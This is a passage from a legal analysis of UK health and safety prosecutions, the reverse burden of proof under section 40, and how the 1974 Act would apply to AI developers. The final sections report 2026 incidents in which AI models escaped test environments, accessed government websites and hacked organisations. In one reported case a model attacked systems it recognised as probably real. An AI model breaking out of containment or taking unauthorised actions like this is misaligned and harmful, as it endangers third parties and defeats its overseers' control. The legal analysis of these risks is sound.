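*Porter* is the only one of these cases in which an appeal court found no material risk, and Lord Hope called the case exceptional. Arguing that a risk was unforeseeable has helped defendants even less on appeal. McManus and Balysz doubted that the change in *Tangerine* would matter in the vast majority of cases, and Veal, whose firm acted in those appeals, asked how many risks are really unforeseeable.

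This is largely because the courts describe the risk broadly. A worker inexplicably entering a running machine sounds unforeseeable, but the prosecution needs to prove only the broader danger of a machine trapping a worker, which is plainly foreseeable. The details of the accident help the defendant mainly at the next stage, as they did in *HTM*, because an employer cannot reasonably be expected to spend much on preventing something nobody would expect a worker to do.

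Juries also decide most disputes about whether a risk was material. The Court of Appeal said so in *EGS*, and LCCSA's *R v Willmott Dixon Construction Ltd* (2012), a note from a London solicitors' association, reports the same ruling in a case about asbestos removal in a department store. A judge will therefore seldom stop a case early, and jurors who have just heard how somebody died may be reluctant to call the risk trivial. Hughes recognised this danger and said that a judge may warn jurors against giving the death too much weight.

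The critics are therefore mostly right about the first stage when somebody has died using heavy machinery or working near traffic. But the first stage is easy to prove in these cases partly because the work is dangerous, and proving it does not make a conviction certain. Juries acquitted in *HTM* and *Electricity North West* although three men had died. The nine contested cases also do not show how often employers win, because they leave out guilty pleas and cases that HSE decided not to bring.

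### The jury's questions in order

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Electricity North West Ltd* (2018) sets out the questions the trial judge gave the jury. John Flowers, an experienced linesman, was clearing ivy from a wooden electricity pole in November 2013. He accidentally sawed through the belt that held him in place and fell to his death. He was not wearing a fall-arrest lanyard, a rope designed to stop a fall. Everyone agreed that the work should have been done from a mobile platform or, failing that, a ladder.

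The table applies the order of questions under section 2 to his case.

| Question | Who must prove it | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company owe the duty? | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | It employed Mr Flowers |
| Did it expose linesmen clearing ivy to a material risk? | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | He was working at height without a lanyard, but company rules required one for climbing and preferred a platform |
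| Was it not reasonably practicable to do more? | Company, on the balance of probabilities | It had trained staff and written procedures, but no platform was set aside for the job |

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the jury must acquit without considering the third.

The jury acquitted the company under section 2. The trial judge thought the jury could have stopped at the second question and concluded that nobody would foreseeably attempt the job from a ladder, because there was one platform at the company's yard and another on site, which tree cutters were using. That would be a surprising conclusion, since a man had climbed a ladder to do the job and died. Jurors do not give reasons, and they may instead have accepted that the company had done enough.

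The same jury convicted the company of failing to plan work at height properly. The Court of Appeal upheld that conviction because the planning duty is strict and applies even when no risk is foreseeable.

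## Whether the defendant should have to prove that nothing more was practicable

Once the prosecution has proved a material risk, section 40 requires the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A jury can therefore convict even if it has a reasonable doubt about whether any further precaution was reasonably practicable. Defendants have argued that this breaches the presumption of innocence, and in 2002 a Crown Court judge agreed. The appeal courts have since rejected the argument three times. The third time, in 2021, the Court of Appeal hardly discussed the argument because it thought the House of Lords had already decided the point.

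### The fall from the bales

The dispute about the burden of proof is older than the 1974 Act. In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967), a House of Lords case, a factory worker had to stand on bales of pulp to unload them from railway wagons. One tipped up, and he fell and was injured. He sued under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, the section Mrs Baker later relied on. That section did not specify who had to prove what was reasonably practicable.

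Mr Nimmo claimed that the bales were insecure, but deliberately did not claim that his employer could have made them safe. The employer said it could not reasonably have done so because it had no control over how the wagons were loaded. It asked the Scottish courts to dismiss the case because Mr Nimmo had left out an essential part of it, and they did.

The House of Lords revived the claim by three votes to two. The majority thought that if a statute's wording does not settle who bears the burden of proof, a court should consider the statute's purpose and which side could more easily prove the matter. The section was meant to give workers a safe place to work, and an employer can usually explain why a precaution was impossible more easily than a worker can show that it was possible.

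Lord Reid dissented. Because breaking section 29 was also a criminal offence, he thought a worker claiming damages had to prove every fact that a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard. He compared the section with a Scottish law under which parents commit an offence if their child fails "without reasonable excuse" to attend school regularly. The lack of an excuse is part of that offence. On the same reasoning, an employer commits an offence only if a workplace is unsafe and the employer could reasonably have made it safe.

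He also explained that the burden matters in practice because a worker who bears it must say before the trial how the place could have been made safe, and bring evidence to support that. If the employer bears it, the worker can wait for the employer's witnesses and cross-examine them.

Lord Reid's reading fits the words of the section better, but the majority's is fairer to an injured worker, who may know little about how the employer buys and unloads its materials. The fairness argument is weaker in a criminal trial, because an inspector can enter the premises, question people and demand documents.

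Parliament avoided the same uncertainty in the 1974 Act by expressly putting the burden of proof on the accused. Lord Hope later remarked that the Act does not leave the matter "to implication" (Green and Moody, 2021, *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*).

### The human-rights challenge

The Human Rights Act 1998 gave defendants a new argument against having to prove that nothing more was practicable. Under Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone charged with a crime "shall be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". A judgment published by The National Archives considers this alongside section 3 of the 1998 Act, which requires courts to read statutes compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. A court might therefore "read down" the words "for the accused to prove" in section 40, so that the accused only had to raise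 the issue with some evidence.

The Convention allows some reverse burdens. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights said that states must keep them within reasonable limits that take into account how much is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

The House of Lords considered those limits in *R v Lambert* (2001), where the statute required a person caught carrying drugs to prove that he did not know what he had. The Lords thought the statute should impose only an evidential burden. Lord Steyn called a legal burden "a far more drastic interference with the presumption of innocence", and HSE quotes the passage to its prosecutors. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases*, a set of notes for law students, points out that this part of the decision was obiter. Most of the judges held that the 1998 Act did not apply to convictions from before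 it came into force, so Mr Lambert lost his appeal.

The decision still encouraged other defendants to try the argument. In May 2002, Judge Robertshaw had to decide how to direct a jury on section 40 in *HSE v Klockner Moeller*, a prosecution under section 6 of the 1974 Act. He ruled that the company bore only an evidential burden. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* quotes his reasons.

The judge thought that the substance of the offence was failing to take reasonably practicable steps. If the company had to disprove that failure, the prosecution would need to prove only formal and uncontroversial matters, and the company would have to establish its own innocence. HSE had already listed in detail the steps it said the company should have taken. He saw no injustice in making HSE prove what it was "prepared and able to allege with such particularity".

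Unlike Lord Reid, he accepted that the burden could differ between civil and criminal cases, because a claim for damages leads to compensation and a prosecution leads to punishment. He also thought that an evidential burden on the defence would not be heavy, but would not be "negligible" either.

His point about detailed allegations works well for section 6, but less well for sections 2 and 3, where, after *Chargot*, the prosecution need not identify the missing precaution. Judge Robertshaw's ruling did not bind other judges, and Crown Courts reached conflicting decisions until the Court of Appeal considered the question that December.

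### The reversing digger

*R v Davies* (2002) concerned a small plant-hire firm. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*, David Davies told a subcontractor that he could go home. He then shouted to an employee to bring a JCB, a mechanical digger, to the workshop and park it close to the truck he was repairing. The employee reversed it with a restricted view behind him and crushed the subcontractor between the two vehicles.

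Mr Davies said he had done everything reasonably practicable, because his shouted instructions and the digger's flashing lights should have alerted the man. The trial judge told the jury that Mr Davies had to prove this on the balance of probabilities. The jury convicted him, and he had to pay a £15,000 fine and more than £22,000 in costs.

On appeal, Lord Justice Tuckey accepted part of the defence's argument. The duty was only to do what was reasonably practicable, so failing to do that was part of the offence. Section 40 therefore made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", because a jury could convict while it still had a reasonable doubt. The state had to show that the inroad was justified, necessary and proportionate.

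He asked three questions, which Lord Hope had suggested in *Kebilene*, an earlier case on anti-terrorism law:

- What must the prosecution prove before the burden passes to the defendant?
- Will the defendant find the matter difficult to prove, or does it know the facts or have ready access to them?
- What threat to society is the law meant to combat?

The court decided that the legal burden was justified. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises its five reasons:

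1. The Act protects people's health and safety, and duty-holders have chosen to run a regulated activity, probably for gain. They must accept the controls that come with it.
2. The prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed the duty and that people were exposed to a risk.
3. The defendant should not find its case hard to prove, because it knows the facts.
4. If the prosecution had to disprove the defendant's case, the trial would concentrate on what the regulator thought should have been done, instead of what the defendant did or ought to have done. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, only the defendant might have the necessary expertise.
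5. The defendant could not be sent to prison.

The second reason is a response to Judge Robertshaw's complaint that the prosecution would have almost nothing to prove. *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, an online case summary, reports that Tuckey said proving the duty and the risk "is not a formality". He added that the defence is flexible, because the Act does not restrict how a defendant may show that it did enough.

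The third reason is less convincing. A defendant knows what it did, but it has to prove that nothing *more* was reasonably practicable. That depends partly on what equipment others sell and how other firms do the same job. HSE probably knows more than a small plant-hire firm about safe ways to reverse a digger. The argument from expertise is much stronger for a company that designed an unusual process and employs most of the people who understand it. Tuckey had such companies in mind when he mentioned state-of-the-art technology, but the rule he upheld covers every employer.

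### Lord Hope's approval and his reservation

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *Chargot* (2008), the case of the overturned dumper truck. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, quotes Lord Hope's reasoning. He began with Lord Bingham's statement in *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) that no rule of thumb decides whether a reverse burden is justified and that a court must examine the particular provision.

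The burden of proof depends heavily on the statutory provision. In *Sheldrake*, the Lords decided two appeals together and reached opposite results, as LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference No.4 of 2002* (2004) records. A drunk person in charge of a car had to prove that he was not likely to drive it, because he knew his own intentions best. But a person accused of belonging to a banned organisation had only an evidential burden under the Terrorism Act 2000.

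Lord Hope then compared employers with the defendants in two earlier cases. In *Lambert*, a person carrying drugs might have no idea what was in the bag. In *R v Johnstone* (2003), which concerned counterfeit goods, the Lords upheld a legal burden because traders can be expected to take some care about where their stock comes from. He thought employers were more like the traders, because they could reasonably be expected to accept the principles behind sections 2 and 3 and to have the means of meeting them. The blog post describes this "almost casual" approach as refreshing.

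Lord Hope said that *Davies* was right "essentially for the right reasons", but he had difficulty with some of its paragraph 26, particularly the third sentence. That appears to be the sentence in which Tuckey said there might be a real dispute about whether the defendant had breached the safety standard "where the cause of an accident is unknown or debatable". *Chargot* was such a case, and the prosecution did not have to prove the cause. Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, an online summary, also describes the decision as approving *Davies* while correcting it on this point.

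The correction matters because Tuckey thought the burden fair partly because of what the prosecution had to prove first. *Chargot* made that easier to prove but left the defendant's burden unchanged.

Another of Tuckey's reasons is no longer true. He called the absence of any risk of prison "undoubtedly an important factor", but by the time of *Chargot* Parliament had passed the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008, which introduced prison sentences. Lord Hope thought this did not make the burden disproportionate, given the purpose of the legislation. He said so about five weeks before the new penalties took effect, in a case where none of the defendants could go to prison.

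### The scalding in the nursing home

In 2015 a nursing-home resident died after scalding water burned her legs while two carers were bathing her. The prosecution said the home should have had properly maintained thermostatic mixer valves, which limit the water temperature. The bath had a valve, but it was the wrong type, nobody had serviced it, and it was defective. The prosecution also said the staff lacked adequate training. The company, AH Ltd, was charged under section 3 and one of its directors under section 37.

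Both pleaded not guilty. Before the trial, they asked Mrs Justice Thornton to rule that section 40 imposed only an evidential burden. She refused, and in March 2021 the Court of Appeal refused them permission to appeal. The table lists the main arguments and the courts' answers to them.

| Defence argument | Answer | How the Court of Appeal dealt with it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable practicability is part of the offence, so the prosecution should prove it | *Davies* agreed that it is part of the offence but held that the exception was justified | Said *Chargot* was binding |
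| "Regulatory" crime is an arbitrary category | *Chargot* relied on what employers can reasonably be expected to accept and do | Said *Chargot* was binding |
| HSE has ample powers, and experts can help the jury | *Davies* said that only the defendant may have the expertise in complicated cases | Said *Chargot* was binding |
| Individuals can now go to prison | *Chargot* said that the Act's purpose still justified the burden | Said *Chargot* was binding, since Parliament had already changed the penalties |
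| HSE inspectors now issue notices of contravention, for which they must be satisfied that more was reasonably practicable | HSE can prosecute without issuing a notice | Answered it on the merits |

The court also said it could not see how *Tangerine* helped the defence. It therefore engaged with only the two weakest points. On the others, Lord Justice Bean gave what he called the "short and simple answer" that the House of Lords had approved *Davies*. He added that the burden was not disproportionate and called Mrs Justice Thornton's ruling "unarguably correct", but did not go through the reasons.

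He accepted that Lord Hope's approval might have been obiter in a limited sense, because the Lords had given permission to appeal on a slightly different question. There was still a reason to treat it as binding. The defendants in *Chargot* had used the presumption of innocence to argue that the prosecution must identify their failings, and Lord Hope could hardly reject that argument without deciding whether section 40 was fair. The Court of Appeal would also have been very reluctant to depart from its own decision in *Davies*, even if *Chargot* had never reached the Lords.

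### How good the defence's arguments were

Jamas Hodivala, the company's barrister, pointed out that Parliament could have imposed an absolute duty with a separate defence, but had not. He relied on a 1993 Privy Council case, *Attorney General v Lee Kwong-kut*, in which Lord Woolf said that an exception to the normal burden is easier to justify if the prosecution still has to prove the essential ingredients of the offence.

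How Parliament arranges the words should not matter much. The Coal Mines Act 1911, which applied in *Edwards*, did have a separate defence, and the mine owner had to prove just as much. Hodivala's better point is that the prosecution does not have to prove that the employer was to blame. Every building site exposes its workers to material risks, including sites run by excellent employers. An employer is to blame only if it could reasonably have done more, and the defendant has to prove that it could not.

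He also attacked the idea that health and safety offences are "regulatory" rather than "truly criminal". In 2010 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had called this distinction "familiar but misleading". Hodivala said that *Johnstone* did not help the prosecution either, because the trader there had to prove something about his own ignorance, while an employer has to prove an objective fact about what was practicable.

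This is a fair criticism of the label. Tuckey's point that employers have chosen to run a business that may endanger others does not depend on the label. But it would also apply to drivers. The defence noted that 160,597 people were injured on the roads in 2018, yet the prosecution must prove that a driver was dangerous or careless. The best reply is that jurors can usually judge driving from witnesses and their own experience, but not a chemical process.

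The argument about HSE's powers is strong for ordinary accidents. Hodivala said that both sides call experts in virtually every health and safety trial, and that prosecutors always tell the jury what the defendant should have done. Since 1994 juries have been able to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, so a company takes a risk if it withholds relevant knowledge. The Court of Appeal had relied on similar reasoning in *R v Webster* (2010), when it reconsidered a reverse burden for corruption. In *AH Ltd*, an expert could easily have told a jury which valve the bath needed and what it would have cost, but an expert might struggle to do the same for a plant that is the only one of its kind.

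Neither court dealt fully enough with the possibility of prison. Green and Moody report that about 8% of health and safety convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody. Kingsley Napley's *Health and Safety / Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's review of the previous year's prosecutions, also mentions custodial sentences for directors and other individuals.

Company directors have some protection because the prosecution must prove their consent, connivance or neglect beyond reasonable doubt, even if the company's own guilt depends on section 40. A sole trader lacks this protection because the duty falls on him personally. If Mr Davies were tried today, he could go to prison even if the jury were unsure whether he could have done more.

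*AH Ltd* appears to be the latest appeal ruling on this question as of late 2026. Lower courts must follow it, so any change would probably have to come from the Supreme Court or Parliament.

### When the burden decides the verdict

Suppose a forklift truck hits a visitor in a warehouse. The prosecution has proved that the company owed the visitor a duty and exposed her to a material risk. The only remaining question is whether a fenced walkway was reasonably practicable. The table shows the result for different levels of confidence that the walkway was reasonably practicable. The example treats being "sure" as 95% confidence, although English courts do not put a number on it.

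| Confidence that a walkway was reasonably practicable | Verdict under section 40 | Verdict if the prosecution had to make the jury sure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 50% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 60% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 90% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 98% | Guilty | Guilty |

Who bears the burden of proof determines the verdict whenever the jury's confidence is at least 50% but below 95%. If the company had only an evidential burden and met it, the results would be those in the last column.

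Each rule leads to mistakes. Imagine 100 such trials in which the jury is 60% confident that the company failed to do everything reasonably practicable, and is right in 60 of them. Under section 40, the juries would convict all 100 companies, including the 40 that had done everything reasonably practicable. Under the ordinary rule, they would acquit all 100, including the 60 that had not. At 90% confidence, section 40 would lead to ten mistaken convictions, and the ordinary rule to 90 mistaken acquittals.

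In the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Baker*, Lord Dyson thought the burden of proof was likely to decide few cases of that kind. That is probably right for civil claims, where the same standard of proof applies to both sides. If the judge is 60% confident that the walkway was practicable, the injured visitor wins whoever has the burden. The burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. In a criminal trial, moving the burden to the defendant also lowers the confidence needed for a conviction from near certainty to 50%, so many more cases could depend on who has the burden.

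A defendant's task becomes harder when the trial involves several possible precautions. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 30% chance that the walkway was reasonably practicable and, independently, a 30% chance that speed limiters on the forklifts were. Each precaution, taken alone, was probably not required. But the chance that neither was reasonably practicable is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the company narrowly fails to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

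The example shows why it is hard to prove that "nothing more" was practicable, even though real jurors do not multiply probabilities and the practicability of one precaution often affects that of another. Casemine also reports that, under *Chargot*, jurors need not agree on which failing the defendant was guilty of.

### What the conviction figures show

HSE wins most of the cases it brings. The table combines HSE's own figures for 2024/25 with earlier figures from the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* and later figures from Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

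| Period | Prosecutions | Conviction rate | Prosecutions without a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 216 | 94% | About 13 |
| 2024/25 | 246 | 96% | About 10 |
| 12 months reported in July 2026 | 250 | 88% | About 30 |

These figures show that a company facing prosecution will probably be convicted, but not how much section 40 contributes to that. They include defendants who pleaded guilty and do not record what was disputed at trial. Some defendants may have won because they owed no duty or because there was no material risk. The number of unsuccessful prosecutions roughly tripled between the last two rows although section 40 had not changed, so other things affect the rate.

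One of them is which cases HSE chooses to prosecute. Since 2022 its lawyers, rather than its inspectors, have made that decision. HMCPSI, the inspectorate for public prosecutors, found in November 2025 that those lawyers were making good decisions and following the official code for prosecutors. A regulator that brings only strong cases would have a high conviction rate whichever side had the burden of proof.

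The burden may also have effects that cannot be seen in trial results. A company that expects a jury to be 60% confident that it could have done more has good reason to plead guilty under section 40, but might fight the case under the ordinary rule. HSE may bring cases that it would otherwise drop. To measure the effect, a researcher would at least have to separate guilty pleas from contested trials and identify the trials decided on reasonable practicability, and would still not know how confident the juries had been.

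### How defendants discharge the burden

A defendant usually starts with what it did before the accident. Training records, written procedures, maintenance logs and warning signs can show that it had thought about the danger and acted on it. HTM, whose workers were electrocuted by overhead power lines, relied on training and signs and won. Mr Davies relied on a shouted instruction and some flashing lights. Mr Nimmo's employer wanted to show that it had no control over how the wagons were loaded. A fact like that can make a precaution impracticable for one business even if it would be easy for another.

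But the defendant also has to address the precautions it did not take. It may call an expert to say that a proposed precaution would not have worked, would have created another danger, or would have cost far too much for the risk it removed. It can also point to industry guidance, what similar businesses did, and evidence that the accident was very unlikely.

Prosecutors can answer this evidence in advance. HSE's guide to this "advance rebuttal" suggests using experts, official guidance and evidence of wider practice. If the defence is likely to blame an employee's unexpected behaviour, prosecutors may also call evidence on how people tend to behave at work, known as human factors. They can also use the hierarchy of control measures, which ranks removing a danger above relying on workers to be careful. A company that only gave its staff instructions may then have to explain why it did not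 remove the danger.

A recent acquittal shows how a defendant can combine the arguments. Hubbard's *Health & Safety Duties in Focus* describes the trial of Mr and Mrs Prest, who ran a farm business in Monmouthshire. They had hired a gardener to spray weedkiller on their estate, and a quad bike carrying the spray tank crushed him. The prosecution said that they should have given him protective equipment and adequate training on the bike. The Prests replied that he was working on their home, not for their business, and that they had in any case done everything reasonably practicable. The jury acquitted them, but we can't tell from the verdict which argument it accepted. If it accepted the first, the couple did not have to prove that they had done everything reasonably practicable.

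Good records from before the accident are probably the most useful evidence, particularly if they explain why the business rejected a precaution. In *Edwards* the National Coal Board had no such assessment to show. A note written at the time is more persuasive than a calculation commissioned by the company's lawyers after a death, though it can hurt the company if it shows that managers knew about the danger but underestimated it.

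The same evidence can help a defendant who is convicted. When choosing the sentence, a judge may consider how far the defendant fell short of what was reasonably practicable. A company that narrowly fails to prove its case may therefore receive a smaller fine than one that took no precautions.

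## How the existing UK duty would apply to an AI developer

The 1974 Act already requires every employer in Great Britain, including AI developers, to do what is reasonably practicable to protect people's health and safety. The UK appears to have no statute specifically for the most capable AI models, so this general duty is the main safety law that a developer would face while training or testing one. The duty is limited to health and safety. No reported prosecution shows how a court would apply it to a model, so the best guide is the case law on mines, factories and fuel pipelines.

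### Which harms section 3 covers

Training and testing models are part of an AI developer's business, so its duty to outsiders under section 3 covers both. Suppose a model under test could disable a hospital's computers, which might force doctors to postpone operations or treat patients without seeing their records. The developer could break the duty by exposing patients to that danger, even if the model never reached a hospital.

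Developers often pay other firms to test their models. If a British testing firm left an internet connection open by mistake, prosecutors could charge the firm, the developer or both, because neither can delegate its duty. The developer could still argue that it had chosen a competent firm and checked its arrangements.

The duty covers only harm to health or safety, which excludes much of what people fear from AI. The table assumes that a model causes each kind of harm during a test.

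| What the model does | Does section 3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Disrupts a British hospital and delays treatment | Probably |
| Shuts down a chemical plant's safety controls | Probably |
| Copies patients' records without affecting their care | Probably not |
| Steals money from a bank | No |
| Spreads false information about an election | No |
| Disrupts a hospital abroad | Uncertain |

An incident in Australia shows how narrow the duty is. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation in June. One site belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime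 minister said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Both sides said they had no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. A British developer whose model did the same to a British health department might break other laws, but it would be hard to show that the model had put anyone's health at risk.

It is uncertain whether the 1974 Act covers harm abroad, because it extends to Great Britain and, by order, to certain other places such as offshore installations. A prosecutor could argue that section 3 regulates how a company runs its business, and that a developer in London runs its business there even if the patients are in Sydney. The developer would reply that Parliament meant to protect people in Great Britain.

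### Whether software is an "article for use at work"

Section 6 covers a model only if it is an article for use at work. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* defines such an article as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of that plant. "Plant" includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A model that controls a warehouse robot fits the definition fairly easily, because it is a component of a machine. The definition is harder to apply to a model that an office worker uses through a web browser. The model may be "equipment", but the worker's employer never receives an object, and the Act defines "supply" in terms of sale, lease and hire.

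The government has taken the wider view. In 2018 a member of the House of Lords asked whether section 6 covered AI that controls physical things at work, AI that designs articles for use at work, and AI that supports human decisions affecting safety. The government replied that the section "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*), without distinguishing between the three uses. It also said that the Act specifies no particular tests, so the designer or supplier must develop tests good enough to show that the product is safe.

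A minister's answer does not bind a court, and this one gave no reasons. The department did not show how the duty works in practice either. Parallel Parliament records a later question about what section 6 testing had been done on AI supplied to the department itself. The reply mentioned cooperation with other parts of government but named no tests.

A developer on trial would have one advantage under section 6 over section 3, because after *Chargot* the prosecution must say which measure was missing only under section 6. Section 6 mainly concerns whether a product is safe for people to use at work, so it is a poor fit for an accident during testing. Prosecutors would probably choose section 3 if a model under test endangered strangers.

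### HSE's position on AI

HSE says the 1974 Act applies to AI in the workplace because the Act sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. An employer must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce the risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects the precautions to address cyber security threats. HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, under separate product safety rules.

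HSE hopes that employers will eventually manage AI like any other risk, rather than as a novel one. For now, HSE has few benchmarks to offer. It plans new guidance for 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, and it is helping to write international standards. It is also researching how relying on AI affects human judgement in high-hazard industries.

The statement does not discuss companies that train or test general-purpose models. Neither it nor HSE's earlier version, dated December 2025, mentions any enforcement action over AI. This may be partly because local councils generally enforce the Act in offices, where most AI developers' staff work, and HSE describes its role as covering workplaces where it is the enforcing authority. The duty in section 3 is wider than the activity HSE describes, but it is unlikely to affect a developer if no inspector checks compliance.

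### What the Jurisdiction Taskforce said about negligence

A patient could not sue for breach of section 3 and would probably sue in negligence instead. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on civil liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026. The Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports, aims to clarify how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

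The UKJT's statement concludes that English law can largely deal with harm from AI through established areas of law, including contract, negligence and product liability, without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the statement treats negligence as the law that often decides who pays when the parties have no contract. The injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm, and in many cases those requirements will be easy to apply.

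The Taskforce's page introducing *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, calls the statement "authoritative", but the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that it is not legally binding. It covers only unintended harm and only private law, so it does not establish what the 1974 Act requires. It is still relevant to a prosecution because *Baker* closely linked reasonable practicability to negligence. A civil ruling on what a careful developer should have done would help a criminal court answer a similar question.

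A patient would have to prove an injury and its cause, whereas a prosecutor could rely on the risk alone but would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

### An example: testing a model on the live internet

Suppose a British developer tests a model's hacking skills while the model has live internet access. To measure those skills fully, the developer has switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Suppose too that the model is capable enough to reach British hospital systems and disrupt treatment. This example differs from the real incidents of 2026, which involved American developers whose published accounts do not report any injured patients.

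The first of these disclosures came in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. The incident affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which models had got into real organisations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

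Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another company had run those tests and left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told they had no access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

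The British developer in the example made the same choice as the Institute. The precaution in dispute is isolation, which means running the test in a closed environment with no route to the internet.

### Whether there was a material and foreseeable risk

The developer would argue that the danger was remote, because the model would have to go beyond its task, come across a hospital, get into its systems and disrupt something a patient depended on. Exolum made a similar argument about its leaking pipeline and lost.

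The prosecution would still need experts, as it did in *Exolum*, to show that the model was skilled enough to disrupt a hospital and that nothing in the test reliably kept it away from one. A model that failed simple hacking exercises would not pose a material risk to patients, however recklessly it behaved.

Anthropic's later findings would help the prosecution. In *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, researchers edited the transcript of an incident to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model recognised that real harm had become more likely, but attacked anyway. Anthropic also concluded that such behaviour was narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use, but that would not help a developer charged over its testing. Anthropic considers cyber tests unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because they reward persistence and testers repeat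 them thousands of times.

Since *Tangerine*, the prosecution probably also has to show that some danger was foreseeable, though not the exact accident. That would be easy for a test in September 2026, after several public disclosures, and harder but probably still possible for one in March. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its models' tendencies to explain away evidence that a system was real and to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A developer that read them had reason to expect that a skilled model might overstep the limits of a test.

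### Whether isolation was possible

Isolation was technically possible for at least most tests throughout 2026. The environment in Anthropic's July disclosure was meant to be closed, and correct configuration would have closed it. By October OpenAI was using offline environments for both training and evaluation, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

But isolation can fail, and OpenAI's models had escaped from an environment that was actually sealed. On 20 September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access despite network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the episode again in November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), adds that OpenAI considers training without live internet the most responsible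 course for now, but accepts that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee containment.

Isolation therefore resembles the hydraulic props in *Marshall v Gotham*, which would have given only partial protection. The comparison is imperfect because the props would have missed many roof falls, whereas a closed environment fails only if a model finds a way out.

A few tests need the internet, so the developer must choose between monitoring them closely and not running them. Anthropic now tells outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default, but allows exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its instructions.

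### What isolation would have cost

OpenAI has published the most about the cost. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company halted work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked each workload before letting it resume. In August it also paused some training for two weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models.

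A court should not treat all of this as the burden of isolating a test. The two-week pause also gave OpenAI time to expand its monitoring, and the 20% covers only monitoring. Anthropic's experience suggests that isolating tests is less burdensome. It paused its internal cyber tests only briefly, and by 31 August, a month after its first disclosure, the tests by outside firms had resumed under the new rules. About 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but most of that effort came before the July incidents and had wider aims.

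The developer could add profits lost through delay, but not if the delay would have happened anyway, for example because the model was waiting for other safety checks.

A test on the real internet may also reveal something about a model that a test on a closed copy of it would miss, and the developer could use that knowledge to make the released version safer. This is a stronger argument against isolation than lost profit, because the public shares the benefit.

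### What the standards of the time expected

Under *Baker*, an employer can often rely on recognised practice. The developer's best evidence of such practice would be that a government institute had deliberately given a model live access in a similar test. Evidence about official attitudes also helped the employers in *Baker*.

The evidence is weaker here. The AI Security Institute does not enforce safety law, and its choice of method for one test is not a published code. Live testing also lacked the long record without mishap that *Stokes* requires, because companies had not been testing models this skilled for long and reports of mishaps were available to everyone in the industry by August 2026.

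The date of the test could therefore decide the case.

| Date of the test | What the industry had published or done | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic had described reckless behaviour in system cards, but had not disclosed these incidents | Arguable defence |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported incidents, and Anthropic had made offline cyber tests the default | Weak, unless the test needed the internet and the developer could stop it quickly |
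| December 2026 | Anthropic had cut live access for internal evaluations, and OpenAI for frontier training | Very weak without a good reason for the exception |

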